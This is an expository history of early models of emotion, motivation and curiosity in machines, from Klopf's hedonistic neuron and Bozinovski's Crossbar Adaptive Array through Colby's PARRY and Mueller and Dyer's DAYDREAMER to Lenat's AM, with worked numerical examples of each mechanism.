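Harry Klopf, whose theory later influenced Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, proposed in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (1972) that a neuron maximises its excitation and minimises its inhibition. Excitation reduces the voltage across the cell's membrane, which is called depolarisation, and makes the cell more likely to fire. Klopf identified depolarisation with pleasure and its opposite, hyperpolarisation, with pain. In his theory, a neuron maximises pleasure minus pain over a period of time.

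Klopf drew an analogy between brains and societies. Both are networks that adapt and survive the loss of many members, so he suggested that a neuron might resemble a person. Aristotle had held that people aim at happiness, and Klopf concluded that the neuron is a "hedonist". He admitted that this reasoning was not rigorous and said he would not have pursued it so far without support from experiments. One of his examples was epilepsy, in which a damaged area sends unusual signals to healthy tissue, and that tissue gradually becomes overactive or underactive itself. He explained this as the healthy neurons adapting to a constant supply of pleasure or pain.

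Most theories of the time took homeostasis to be the goal of living systems. Klopf coined the word heterostasis for a condition in which some internal variable is at its maximum. A *heterostat* uses feedback to move towards that condition and may never reach it. When Klopf wrote that a neuron seeks pleasure, he meant only that it moves in this way, without assuming that it plans anything.

A neuron in his model adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the sum reaches a threshold. The connections (synapses) that were active at that moment then become open to change for a few seconds. If more excitation follows, the active exciting synapses grow stronger. If inhibition follows, the active inhibiting ones do. The size of the change is roughly

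Δw = k × |Σ|

where k is a constant and Σ measures how strongly the later signals excite or inhibit the neuron.

Suppose a flash of light reaches a neuron through an exciting synapse with a weight of 0.7 and an inhibiting one with a weight of −0.1. The sum is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, so the neuron fires. With k at 0.4 and Σ at 0.5, the exciting weight rises to 0.9, and the next flash gives a sum of 0.8. If Σ is −0.5 instead, the inhibiting weight changes to −0.3, the sum drops to 0.4 and the neuron no longer fires at the flash. No synapse weakens under these rules, so when a response has brought pain, added inhibition stops it while the original excitation remains.

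A neuron could also maximise its pleasure by setting every inhibiting weight to zero and every exciting weight to its upper limit. Klopf ruled this out because such a neuron would learn nothing about the world. His rules change weights only after the neuron has fired, and only according to what follows. He also added a safeguard that he called zerosetting. A synapse that carries the later, rewarding signal does not change in response to it, even if it was also active when the neuron fired. Otherwise an input could strengthen itself merely by repeating.

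Klopf's neuron still has both weaknesses that Griffith and colleagues found in theirs. It strengthens a synapse when excitation follows its firing, whether or not the firing caused the excitation. It also cannot learn directly from consequences that come more than a few seconds later. Klopf partly addressed the second problem with an idea much like Minsky's secondary reinforcement. The same input can reward what came before it and prompt what comes next, so neurons may link events into long chains.

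Klopf expected the pleasure-seeking of single neurons to produce the behaviour of an animal, and argued that cities and nations are heterostats because their members are. That does not follow, since two neurons that inhibit each other can't both maximise their excitation. His account of the brain also depends on particular wiring, in which the limbic system and hypothalamus excite a central region, the reticular formation, when its decisions lead towards homeostasis and inhibit it when they lead away. Hunger is still a matter of balance, but restoring that balance produces pleasure for the neurons that control behaviour.

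Klopf explained curiosity with the same drive for excitation. Repeated stimuli lose their effect through habituation, so an animal has to find new ones to keep its neurons excited. This accounts for why animals seek more stimulation, which Hull's theory had trouble explaining. It does not explain why animals often avoid novelty, unless very strange things also cause inhibition.

### The Crossbar Adaptive Array

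In 1981 Stevo Bozinovski, working in the Adaptive Networks Group at the University of Massachusetts in Amherst, designed a network that attaches an emotion to every situation. He wanted a neural network that could learn when reward arrives long after the action that earned it, and one that could learn with no external reinforcement. He called the result, the Crossbar Adaptive Array, the first artificial brain. It is essentially a grid of weights, with a column for each situation and a row for each action.

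In situation s, the network chooses an action a by comparing the weights in that column, with some randomness. The action leads to a new situation, s′. The network computes an emotional value, v(s′), from the weights in the column for s′, and adds it to the weight of the action it has just taken:

w(a, s) ← w(a, s) + v(s′)

A positive value makes the action more likely the next time the network is in state s, and a negative value makes it less likely. The same weights therefore choose actions and produce the emotions that reward them. The rule uses no external reward.

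In Bozinovski's network, the first emotions are inherited. Before the network begins to act, it receives initial weights from what he called the genetic environment. These weights make a few situations pleasant or unpleasant and leave the rest neutral.

In a constructed example, a vehicle starts at a junction. A left turn leads to a pit and a right turn to a corridor. In the corridor, going left leads back to the junction and going right leads to a charger. The vehicle returns to the junction after reaching the pit or the charger. The inborn weights are +1 for every action at the charger, −1 for every action in the pit and 0 elsewhere. For simplicity, the emotional value of a situation is the largest weight in its column.

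| Weight | At the start | After trip 1 | After trip 2 | After trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left at the junction | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Right at the junction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Left in the corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right in the corridor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

On the first trip the vehicle turns left into the pit, and the unpleasant value lowers the weight of that turn. On the second it reaches the charger through the corridor. The corridor was still neutral when the vehicle entered it, so only the last step gains weight. By the third trip the corridor has a value of 1, which rewards the right turn at the junction. The pleasant value has moved back from the charger one step per trip, as the paths did in STeLLA. STeLLA's experimenters supplied a reward light, but this vehicle's preference for the charger is stored in its own weights.

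In this simple version, feedback can also make places more pleasant without bringing the vehicle to the charger. Suppose that on a fourth trip the vehicle turns right at the junction, and the corridor's value of 2 raises the weight of that turn from 1 to 3. Random variation then sends the vehicle left in the corridor, back to the junction. The junction now has a value of 3, so the weight for going left in the corridor rises from 0 to 3, while the weight for going right to the charger is still 2. From then on the vehicle tends to go back and forth between the junction and the corridor, and every lap makes both more pleasant. Minsky had warned of this kind of instability in machines that learn from rewards they generate themselves.

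Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, prevents such runaway loops. It also uses the value of the next situation to judge an action, but it moves the old estimate towards a target instead of adding to it each time. The target is the reward just received plus the discount factor times the value of the next situation. With a discount factor of 0.9, every lap without a reward lowers the values in the loop, until the charger becomes the better choice.

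Bozinovski's use of emotion was early. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, cover 52 papers and trace computer scientists' interest in emotion mainly to work by Cañamero in 1997 and by Gadanho and Hallam in 1998. They describe one view that emotions prepare an animal to act, as fear prepares it to flee, and another that emotions are feedback that shapes later behaviour. The emotional value in Bozinovski's network is mainly feedback, though it comes from the same weights that guide the next action.

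The network generates its reinforcement internally, but its rewards are not intrinsic. The vehicle's pleasure at the charger is tied to an outcome its designer wants, and the corridor is pleasant only because it leads to the charger. Nothing in the design rewards the vehicle for seeing something new. Without inborn values, the network would learn nothing. Its weights would all start at zero, so every emotional value would be zero and the learning rule would add zero after every action.

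## Self-esteem as a variable in symbolic programs

Kenneth Colby's simulation of a neurotic patient stored self-esteem as a number, whereas emotions in Bozinovski's network changed the weights that determined the next action. Because Colby was modelling an illness, he wanted the program to protect its self-esteem even if that meant distorting its beliefs.

### Colby's neurotic patient

Kenneth Colby was a fellow at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences in California in 1961–62, according to the center's page about him (CASBS, *Kenneth Colby*). His account of the program appeared in *Computer simulation of personality* (Tomkins and Messick, 1963), among the papers from a June 1962 conference. Colby and John Gilbert followed it with "Programming a Computer Model of Neurosis" in 1964.

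The program stored the patient's beliefs, each with a numerical weight, and looked for conflicts between them. Five numbers, called monitors, reportedly tracked its levels of danger, excitation, pleasure, self-esteem and well-being. The program could respond to a painful conflict with a defence, a rule that rewrote the troublesome belief. In psychoanalysis, defences are the ways people keep painful thoughts out of awareness. For example, a man who is angry with his father may direct the anger at somebody else, or insist that he feels only love.

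A constructed example, with invented numbers and a much simpler rule than a real simulation would need, shows how such a cycle can work. The patient holds the belief "I hate my father" with a weight of 0.8, and the prohibition "I must not hate my father" with a weight of 0.9. The rule for self-esteem is

self-esteem = 1 − (weight of the belief × weight of the prohibition against it)

Self-esteem is therefore 1 − 0.72, or 0.28. If any value below 0.5 triggers a defence, the program has to look for another version of the belief.

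| Version of the belief | Weight of the belief | Weight of the prohibition | Self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|
| I hate my father | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| I am slightly annoyed with my father | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| I hate my boss | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.76 |
| I love my father | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

Any of the three rewritten beliefs would bring self-esteem back above 0.5. The belief about being slightly annoyed is the most accurate, because it keeps the right person and the right kind of feeling. "I love my father" gives the highest self-esteem but is the opposite of the patient's original belief, so a program that only maximised self-esteem would choose the least accurate belief in the table.

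Meanwhile, nothing has changed between the patient and his father. If the original belief also stays in memory at its old weight, the next thought about the father will lower self-esteem again and trigger another defence, and this cycle could repeat for years.

Self-esteem in this example is a controlled variable. A low value determines what the program does now, and the program stops once the value is high enough. It is not a reward signal, because the program learns nothing when the value recovers. The patient's self-esteem also recovers without the patient succeeding at anything, as if a thermostat reached its set temperature by warming its own thermometer.

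Colby was trying to reproduce an illness, so his program did not resolve its conflicts by dealing with their causes. An engineer would call this a fault. In 1964 he published a paper called "Experimental Treatment of Neurotic Computer Programs".

To program a defence mechanism, a designer has to turn a clinical description into an exact operation on a statement. For example, "He took it out on his boss" becomes a rule that keeps the feeling and replaces its object. *On the Generation and Classification of Defence Mechanisms* (Suppes and Warren, 1975) later proposed a general, systematic way to define and generate defences.

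### Fear, anger and mistrust in PARRY

Colby's best-known program, PARRY, simulated a paranoid patient. *Artificial Paranoia* (Colby, Weber and Hilf, 1971) defined paranoid thinking as dominated by false beliefs that other people intend harm. The imaginary patient was a single, 28-year-old post office clerk who bet on horses. He had attacked a bookmaker in a quarrel over a bet and feared that gangsters would injure or kill him in revenge. A psychiatrist could interview him by teletype.

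PARRY scanned each message for signs of harm. A physical threat raised its fear, and an attempt to humiliate or control the patient raised its anger. A rise in either also raised its mistrust. Each variable ran from 0 to 20, and fear and anger rose according to the rule

new level = old level + r × (20 − old level)

where r depends on the message. For example, if an insult has an r of 0.4 and anger stands at 10, the insult adds 0.4 × 10 and raises anger to 14. A second insult of the same kind adds only 0.4 × 6, which brings anger to 16.4. The variable can approach 20 but never pass it.

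After each exchange, anger normally fell by 1, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by 0.05. At those rates, a 4-point rise wears off after 4 exchanges for anger, 14 for fear and 80 for mistrust. Mistrust would not recover completely, though, because every rise in fear or anger also raised its minimum. Fear could not drop below 5 while the patient was expressing his delusions, because Colby and colleagues thought that some anxiety must accompany telling the story.

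"Artificial Paranoia" acknowledges that its particular numbers are somewhat arbitrary. They describe one patient, and the theory specifies only that anger fades quickly, fear slowly and mistrust very slowly.

Colby's draft chapter *The Central Processes of the Model* (1973) explains how these levels affected the replies. PARRY took most replies from prepared lists rather than composing them word by word, and removed each one after using it. If the interviewer asked about a sensitive subject such as sex, anger rose sharply and PARRY chose from a list of hostile, defensive, personal or guarded replies, depending on its mistrust. Asking whether the patient might be paranoid raised anger less than telling him that he was delusional.

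Sympathy usually lowered PARRY's fear and anger. But if both were already high from earlier in the conversation, PARRY treated a sympathetic remark as insincere and gave a hostile reply. If fear was extremely high and PARRY could not classify a message, it ended the interview without saying goodbye.

PARRY at this stage had no variable for self-esteem, although according to the theory behind it, paranoid people are especially sensitive to remarks about their worth. Its variables for fear, anger and mistrust affected its replies, but PARRY did not choose replies to return those variables to a set level. Anger faded with time or with a sympathetic interviewer, whether or not a counterattack had worked. If the interviewer answered a counterattack in kind, PARRY detected another attack, and the two could become locked in the kind of struggle that Colby and colleagues considered typical of paranoid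 conversation.

### Blaming others to avoid humiliation

The next versions of PARRY separated what the patient believed from how he reacted. *The Interaction of Inferences, Affects, and Intentions, in a Model of Paranoia* (Faught, Colby and Parkison, 1974) describes a program with a store of beliefs and a process that changed them by inference. Other processes dealt with emotions, formed intentions and worked out which actions to perform.

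Colby was also developing a new theory of paranoia, which he set out in a 1975 book. According to the theory, a paranoid person searches what people say for evidence that he is inadequate. Accepting such evidence would produce humiliation, a state in which he is unacceptable to himself and to others. He avoids humiliation by blaming somebody else.

William Faught built the theory into a third version of PARRY for his doctoral dissertation. *Motivation and Intensionality in a Computer Simulation Model* (Faught, 1977) describes a process that tries out a response internally before carrying it out. If the interviewer types that the patient does not seem very alert, the process goes through the following steps.

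1. The program infers that the patient may be inadequate.
2. It simulates accepting this belief and predicts humiliation.
3. The prediction acts as a warning, so the program does not accept the belief.
4. It simulates blaming another person instead, perhaps the interviewer, and predicts no humiliation.
5. It carries out the second response and accuses that person.

In the earlier example of the father, self-esteem had to fall before a defence could restore it. Faught's program only has to predict that accepting the belief would hurt, so its patient can avoid humiliation altogether. But if he blames others every time, he never tests the prediction and cannot discover that admitting a small fault would have been bearable.

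Faught saw a related difficulty for therapy. A therapist has to change the beliefs that produce shame, but bringing them up can set off the same paranoid response. Accusing others spares the patient humiliation, but it also keeps those beliefs from being corrected later.

This process rests on a more general account of motivation. The program has six affects, and each grows stronger when the program anticipates a particular condition. Anticipated pain, for instance, strengthens fear. An affect can also grow when the program uses a belief or action connected with it. After growing, the affect gradually fades.

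The affects determine which of many rules the program follows. Some rules interpret a situation and others specify an action, and each lists the conditions under which it applies. The program finds all the rules whose conditions hold and performs whichever of their actions has the strongest affect. In a hypothetical case where answering a question has an affect of 0.3 and accusing the interviewer has one of 0.7, the program makes the accusation. The robot in the example of Colour's value system chose between its commands in much the same way.

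Earlier versions of PARRY contained special processes for paranoia. Faught wanted paranoid behaviour to come from the same mechanisms as normal behaviour, and concluded that paranoia was an extreme distortion of normal processes. Everyone sometimes predicts that an admission will be embarrassing and looks for another explanation. In Faught's patient, this response dominates the conversation.

He also had a goal outside psychiatry: to find out what the main control loop of an autonomous computer should be. His answer included a second system that observes the first and corrects its errors. It becomes active when the first system cannot find a suitable action or is waiting for the interviewer. He thought such methods could help programs recover from errors and deal with incomplete information. For these purposes, a designer would want the machine to acknowledge its mistakes, which the simulated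 patient avoids doing.

### What psychiatrists could judge from an interview

In 1971, Colby and colleagues said they would consider the simulation a success if psychiatrists conducting a diagnostic interview could not tell PARRY from a human patient. Colby and Hilf (1972) reported that it met this kind of standard. Their expert judges, who included psychiatrists and computer scientists, could not distinguish the program from paranoid patients.

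This result is much stronger evidence about PARRY's replies than about the variables that helped select them. A programmer could replace "anger" with a count of recent insults, adjust the thresholds and produce the same conversation, and the judges could not notice the change. Critics of psychological names for program variables would add that the word "anger" had never explained anything.

When Colby and Hilf published their result in December 1972, PARRY had variables for fear, anger and mistrust. The draft chapter of 1973 still describes the same three. The process for avoiding humiliation belongs to the later theory. The judges' failure to recognise the program therefore could not show that paranoid patients are protecting themselves from shame. It could not rule this out either, since an interview might look the same whether or not they are.

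Paranoia was also a convenient illness to simulate. PARRY had no proper parser for English and relied largely on keywords. When it could not interpret a question, it could return to its story about the gangsters. Colby and colleagues pointed out that this would often look like the rigidity typical of paranoid patients. Ignoring a question could not have been explained this way in a simulation of a healthy person, so part of PARRY's success may have come from the symptoms it simulated.

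A designer could learn more about the variables by changing them and watching the effect. PARRY had a strong version and a weak version. In the weak version, the variables started at their lowest levels and rose more slowly, but it also lacked the delusion that the interviewer could draw out in the strong version. If psychiatrists judged the weak version less paranoid, the reason might be the missing delusion rather than the change in the variables.

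A cleaner comparison would change only the affects and keep the beliefs the same. If judges then found the version of the program whose anger rose more slowly less paranoid, this would show that the anger variable affected the program's behaviour. Showing that something comparable operates in human patients would still require evidence from patients, for example that they become more accusatory after remarks that threaten their self-esteem than after equally unpleasant remarks that do not.

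### DAYDREAMER and the response to failure

In the 1980s Erik Mueller and Michael Dyer at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote DAYDREAMER, a program that could either make excuses for a failure or learn from it. *Towards a Computational Theory of Human Daydreaming* (Mueller and Dyer, 1985) describes the program. It takes a short description of an event and produces a series of actions and imagined events in English. Mueller published a book about it in 1990.

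Self-esteem is one of DAYDREAMER's personal goals, along with health, food, friendship, love, possessions, enjoyment and achievement. A goal tree specifies how important each goal is at any given time, so the program can choose between goals that conflict.

Some of these goals depend on needs with numerical levels. *DAYDREAMER goal-based agent*, Mueller's guide to a later version, illustrates the mechanism with a playful extra need, the need to "hack". Its level starts at 0.1, below the threshold, so the program activates a goal with a motivation of 0.6. The program plans to download a file, does so and sets the need's level to 1, then produces a positive emotion with a strength of 0.6.

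Here too the program controls a variable, and a self-esteem need built the same way would work like hunger. The program normally pursues the goal with the highest motivation, but it skips goals that are on hold. In another of Mueller's examples, the romance goal is on hold, so the program looks for entertainment (motivation 0.6) before romance (0.9).

When a personal goal fails, DAYDREAMER produces a negative emotion. The emotion activates what Mueller and Dyer call a control goal, which directs the next daydream. That daydream changes the emotion, and the new emotion may start another daydream. Mueller and Dyer describe four common control goals.

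| Control goal | What activates it | What the program imagines | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | A negative emotion after a failure | A reason why the failure was acceptable | The emotion weakens |
| Revenge | Anger at the person who caused the failure | Turning the tables on that person | A pleasant emotion replaces anger |
| Failure reversal | Memory of a failure | A way in which it could have succeeded | The program may improve a plan |
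| Preparation | An emotionally charged event in the future | What it would do if things went wrong | The program rehearses plans and may reduce fear |

One sequence of daydreams begins when DAYDREAMER asks the actress Debra Winger for a date and she declines. The program records the failure, reports that it feels displeased and looks for a rationalisation. It imagines that she accepted, and a stored memory of another actress working in Paris then leads it to imagine Winger working there too. To keep the relationship going, it would have to follow her, and it would lose its job. The program concludes that success would have led to a serious failure, and its emotion drops to "a bit displeased".

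Like the defences in the neurosis example, this improves the program's condition without changing the outcome. But DAYDREAMER keeps in memory that it asked Winger and that she refused. It adds an imagined consequence that makes the refusal seem less bad.

Another form of rationalisation is closer to the behaviour of Faught's patient. Mueller and Dyer suggest that a person may feel better by blaming a failure on somebody else, bad luck or fatigue. Such an explanation may be true, but a program searching for a way to reduce an unpleasant emotion can accept a convenient but false explanation as readily as a true one.

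DAYDREAMER then becomes angry with Winger and imagines a revenge in which it studies acting, she comes to like the program, and it turns her down. Mueller and Dyer allow revenge daydreams to be fanciful because the daydreams are meant to produce a better feeling, but they require failure reversal to find something the program could realistically have done.

In failure reversal, the program then works backwards from going out with Winger and finds that it would need to be in touch with her, which requires her telephone number. The plan fails because the program does not have the number, so DAYDREAMER adds having it as a condition for plans of this kind. When Mueller and Dyer tell the program that it is near Winger again, it asks for her telephone number.

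This is learning, since a failure has changed what the program does later. The emotion starts the daydream, and the planner then works out what was missing and changes a stored plan. The emotion is therefore not a reward signal of the kind used in reinforcement learning, and stronger disappointment would not by itself teach the program that it needed a telephone number. Later designers instead rewarded agents directly for growing competence.

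Emotional comfort and learning can also conflict. Imagining success improves DAYDREAMER's emotional state at first, but the memory of the real failure soon returns, often more painfully. In one of the daydreams that Mueller and Dyer use as a model, the narrator regrets not having asked for the number. They accept the regret because it accompanies a better plan. A program designed only to raise its self-esteem would avoid such daydreams.

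They give a human example of the same trade-off. A friend of Dyer's had a severe allergic reaction to a bee sting and spent the following year daydreaming about being stung again. In each daydream something different went wrong, such as the sting kit being out of reach or the telephone or car not working. The friend claimed to have planned for many emergencies this way. This is a single recollection with no test of whether the plans would have worked, but it shows why a designer might let a machine dwell on unpleasant possibilities.

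Mueller and Dyer proposed that intelligent computers should daydream when idle, but recognised that as daydreams accumulated, it would become harder to tell real experiences from imagined ones. This matters more for a working machine than for a simulated patient, because a plan that succeeded only in a daydream may fail when the machine tries it.

But rationalisation need not prevent learning. In the published run, the rule that starts failure reversal requires the negative emotion to be weak. The program rationalises the refusal first and then works out that it should have asked for the number, so reducing the disappointment may have made it possible to examine the mistake. The program also kept its original goal after making the excuse, since it still approached Winger when it met her again.

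## Novelty, boredom and interest in machines before 1990

PARRY and DAYDREAMER reacted to trouble, such as an insult or a refusal. Some designers wanted machines that would stay active when nothing was wrong and nobody had set them a task. Their methods ranged from a steering motor that kept turning in the dark to a program that rated possible tasks by how interesting it expected them to be.

### Exploring by default

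In 1948 and 1949 the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two small wheeled robots in Bristol. He called them tortoises because they had shells, and gave them the mock-Latin species name *Machina speculatrix* because they appeared to explore. Each contained only two vacuum tubes.

A light sensor sat on the steering column and always faced the same way as the front wheel. In the dark, one motor drove the tortoise forward while another kept turning the steering, so the tortoise moved in loops and the sensor swept the room. A moderate light stopped the steering motor, and the tortoise headed towards the light. A very bright light started the steering again, so the tortoise veered away before reaching it. When the battery ran low, bright light no longer turned the tortoise away, and it could roll into a lit hutch and recharge.

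In this design, the machine explores by default until a light interrupts it. The tortoise senses brightness and contact with obstacles but keeps no record of where it has been, so it would scan an empty corner the same way the hundredth time as the first. This way of finding a lamp needs little machinery, and to an observer it can look like curiosity. Unlike the tortoise, the rats in the figure-eight runway could change their preferences with experience.

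### A light show that stopped responding

In 1953 Gordon Pask, later a leading figure in British cybernetics, began building Musicolour with Robin McKinnon-Wood. The machine turned live music into a light show, and performers used it in theatres and dance halls during the 1950s. A microphone picked up the music, electronic filters detected features such as high or low notes, and any feature that crossed a threshold triggered lights. The thresholds adapted to what the musician had been playing, so a pattern that went on too long gradually stopped triggering the lights, and the musician had to play something else to bring them back.

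A constructed example with two detectors, one for high notes and one for low notes, shows how this can work. A detector's response is the loudness of its notes minus its threshold, and the lights come on if it is at least 0.2. After each bar, the threshold moves 40% of the way towards the loudness of the detector's notes in that bar. Both thresholds start at 0.3, and the musician plays only high notes, at a loudness of 0.8.

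| Bar | Threshold for high notes | Response | Lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | on |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | on |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.18 | off |

By now the threshold for low notes has fallen to about 0.06, because that detector has picked up nothing for three bars. If the musician switches to low notes, the lights come on at once.

People who describe Musicolour often call this boredom. It resembles habituation, which Klopf later used to explain curiosity, but Musicolour did not seek novelty. It could only withhold its lights until a person supplied some variety. The machine in the example would also respond indefinitely to a dull pattern. If the musician alternates bars of high and low notes, each threshold sinks during its silent bar, so the lights keep coming on. A detector for longer rhythms could catch this repetition, but it would always miss some still longer pattern.

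### PURR-PUSS and the pull of new events

According to Everand's short biography *John H Andreae*, Andreae moved to New Zealand in 1966 and invented PURR-PUSS, the successor to STeLLA, there. PURR stands for "Purposeful Unprimed Rewardable Robot", and PUSS for "Predictor Using Slide and Strings", a component that he and his students had first designed to improve STeLLA's predictions.

PURR-PUSS had to tell apart sequences that STeLLA had confused, such as "two times two equals four" and "three times two equals six". It stored each event together with the events that had led up to it, which Andreae called its context. The last three words before the answer are "times two equals" in both sequences, so it takes a context of four words to tell them apart. But a long context seldom recurs exactly, and a machine that relied on long ones alone would often find no stored match. PURR-PUSS therefore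 used several contexts at once, each covering a different part of the recent past. MacDonald (1984), in *Designing Teachable Robots*, a thesis that Andreae supervised, gives an example in which three separate associations all predict the same action, looking left.

To pursue novelty or reward, PURR-PUSS had to get back to places where something worthwhile had happened. It did this with leak-back, a method kept from STeLLA. Andreae explains it in *1962-6* by describing the machine's memory as a network of pipes. Each remembered step is a small container, with a pipe running back to the step before. The stronger the connection between two steps, the wider the pipe. A rewarded action has a tap that lets liquid in, while a punished one has a drain. The liquid leaks back through the network, and the machine chooses the action that receives the strongest flow.

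Novelty can open a tap in the same way. In a made-up example, an event is novel if it has never before followed the same context, and its tap closes once it has happened in that context a second time. A robot wanders from a hall into a corridor and then a study, where it presses a button and a bell rings for the first time. The bell opens a tap with a strength of 1. The pipe back to the corridor passes on 0.9 of the flow, and the pipe from there to the hall passes on 0.8. A right turn in the hall leads to a charger, which has a reward tap with a strength of 0.6.

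| Choice | Leads to | Flow after the first ring | Flow after the second ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button in the study | The bell | 1 | 0 |
| Go forward in the corridor | The study | 0.9 | 0 |
| Turn left in the hall | The corridor | 0.72 | 0 |
| Turn right in the hall | The charger | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The next time the robot is in the hall, it turns left because 0.72 is more than 0.6, goes back to the study and rings the bell again. The tap then closes, and on its next visit to the hall the robot turns right to the charger. Novelty has made the robot deliberately repeat an accidental discovery once before returning to rewards.

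Andreae wrote that seeking novelty made PURR-PUSS "much more teachable". The example suggests that a teacher who shows such a machine something new does not have to reward every step, because the machine will return to the new event by itself and strengthen the path to it. But this is the designer's own judgement, and he does not compare the machine with and without novelty seeking.

The length of the contexts affects how many events count as novel. If the robot in the example enters the study from the garden, the bell becomes novel again with a long context but not with a short one. Long contexts also make random events a problem. If a radio plays ten different sounds in random order and the machine remembers the last four, there are 10,000 possible contexts, and any of the ten sounds can follow each. The radio can therefore supply 100,000 novel events without teaching the machine anything.

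MacDonald proved, under three assumptions, that leak-back converges on the best choices for reaching a machine's goals. The proof takes the goals as given, so it doesn't address whether a novel event is worth pursuing. MacDonald also responded to Hayes, a critic who had written in 1977 that such a machine could learn only finite automata, systems with a limited number of states, and so could never learn the grammar of an interesting part of English. MacDonald showed how a machine with multiple contexts could learn to act as a Turing machine, the most general kind of computer. This result establishes what a patient teacher could in principle teach such a machine, but not what the machine would discover by following novelty.

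### AM and its agenda

*AM* (1976), Douglas Lenat's Stanford thesis, describes a program that explored elementary mathematics. The program started with 115 concepts, such as set, equality and union, and no knowledge of numbers or proof. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots, which Lenat called facets, for details such as its definition, examples, generalisations and worth. Most slots were blank at first. AM worked by filling them in, which often produced new concepts, and it had about 300 concepts by the time it ran out of time or memory. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, guided this work. Lenat gives their number as 250 in his summary, but his appendix lists 242.

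AM had no theorem to reach and no condition for stopping. Its only aim, Lenat wrote, was to make the interest of its own activities as high as possible. To do this it kept an agenda, a list of tasks such as "fill in examples of primes", and always carried out the one with the highest priority. Heuristics proposed the tasks and attached reasons to them, each with a rating, R, between 0 and 1,000. AM calculated the priority as

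priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000 × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

where A, F and C are the worths of the action, the facet and the concept. The first part, up to the multiplication sign, cannot exceed 1.

Lenat illustrates the formula with the task of checking examples of primes. The task has four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, which give 0.648 for the first part of the formula. Checking has a worth of 100, the examples facet 700 and the concept of primes 800, so the second part is 20 + 210 + 400, or 630. The priority is 0.648 × 630, or 408. AM also used the priority to limit the computing time it spent on a task before moving on. The limit in seconds was about a tenth of the priority, here 41.

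AM counted a reason only once, however many heuristics proposed it. But its reasons were fixed strings of English that it could not interpret, so it could only check whether two were identical. The same reason in different words therefore raised a task's priority twice.

Many of AM's heuristics judged what was interesting. One was that if things rarely pass a test, a less strict version is worth looking for. When AM compared 244 random pairs of lists, only two pairs were equal. The rule multiplied the ratio of failures to successes by three, so generalising equality was rated 3 × 242/2, or 363. A looser version of equality, "has the same length as", later led AM to the natural numbers. Another heuristic favoured operations that turn members of a set into members of the same set. AM also rated a concept more highly when it reached it by separate routes. It arrived at multiplication in four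 different ways and gave it a high worth when they turned out to be equivalent. AM found no obvious properties of exponentiation and stopped exploring it.

AM also had something like boredom. It would not carry out a task whose priority was below a threshold, and it raised the threshold slightly after each completed task. If no task met the threshold, AM spent about a minute looking for new tasks and new reasons for old ones, and lowered the threshold. Lenat intended this to imitate a person whose expectations rise with progress and who grudgingly settles for less when stuck.

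### The route to prime numbers

AM had defined natural numbers by its 44th task and multiplication by its 57th. Soon afterwards it defined the divisors of a number, and at task 65 it found 26 examples, including the divisors of 6, which are 1, 2, 3 and 6. One of its heuristics was to look at extreme cases, so at task 66 it looked for numbers with very few divisors.

| Number of divisors | Examples found | Result |
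|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A conjecture that no such numbers exist |
| 1 | 1 | A conjecture that 1 is the only such number |
| 2 | 24 | A new concept |
| 3 | 11 | A new concept, and a conjecture that all such numbers are perfect squares |

The conjecture about squares led AM to take the square roots of the numbers with three divisors. For example, 49 has the divisors 1, 7 and 49, and its square root, 7, has only the divisors 1 and 7. All the square roots had exactly two divisors, and the square of every number with two divisors had three. AM estimated the probability of a coincidence at less than 0.001 and raised the interest of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600. The user then told AM to call these numbers primes.

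An unexpected connection between two concepts raised the rating. AM judged afterwards how unlikely the pattern would be by chance, without having predicted anything beforehand.

AM then conjectured that every number above 1 is the product of exactly one collection of primes, and rated this as probably very useful. It also arrived at one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and labelled it "cute but useless". AM's heuristics gave it a low rating because the concept of primes had come from division, which made conjectures about multiplication seem more natural than conjectures about addition. Lenat agreed with the rating. AM's measure of interest was closer to an idea's expected usefulness in building further concepts than to whatever has drawn mathematicians to Goldbach's conjecture.

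AM could also lose interest too early, as it did with numbers that are the sum of two primes in only one way. When Lenat repeated the session and a user told AM to continue, it found that the odd numbers of this kind are exactly those that are 2 more than a prime.

### What made AM work

AM's results attracted much attention, and critics asked what had produced them. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that much artificial intelligence research was based on large, impressive-looking programs whose theoretical content was unclear. They used AM as their example and called its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance".

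The thesis gives them some support. Lenat edited AM's printed output for clarity, and the conditions in its heuristics could be almost any program code. He called the priority formula an ad hoc guess with no justification. But he tested some of these choices. Changing the exact numbers seldom mattered much. When he gave all the concepts the same initial worth, AM's performance became noticeably worse but did not collapse. When AM alternated between its best task and a random one, it took twice as long, as one would expect if the random tasks contributed almost nothing. The ratings therefore helped somewhat, though Lenat also cared about appearances, and remarked that the random tasks ruined AM's credibility with the person watching.

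The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. Lenat's experiments only partly address this criticism, because he tested the ratings more thoroughly than the rest of the program.

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, described heuristics as the source of AM's power, and its inability to discover new ones as its apparent limit. Lenat's *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper about AM's successor, gives a deeper explanation. AM stored the definition of each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by changing these programs. For example, the definition of a set of sets tests whether something is a set and whether all its elements are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept.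 Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so small changes to a short definition often produced something meaningful.

On this explanation, much of AM's success came from the language, which supplied good candidates for the interest ratings to choose between. The explanation also accounts for AM's decline. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and most changes to them produced nonsense. The ratings could not make up for the resulting shortage of good candidates. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that the "automated super-mathematicians" AM had seemed to promise never appeared.

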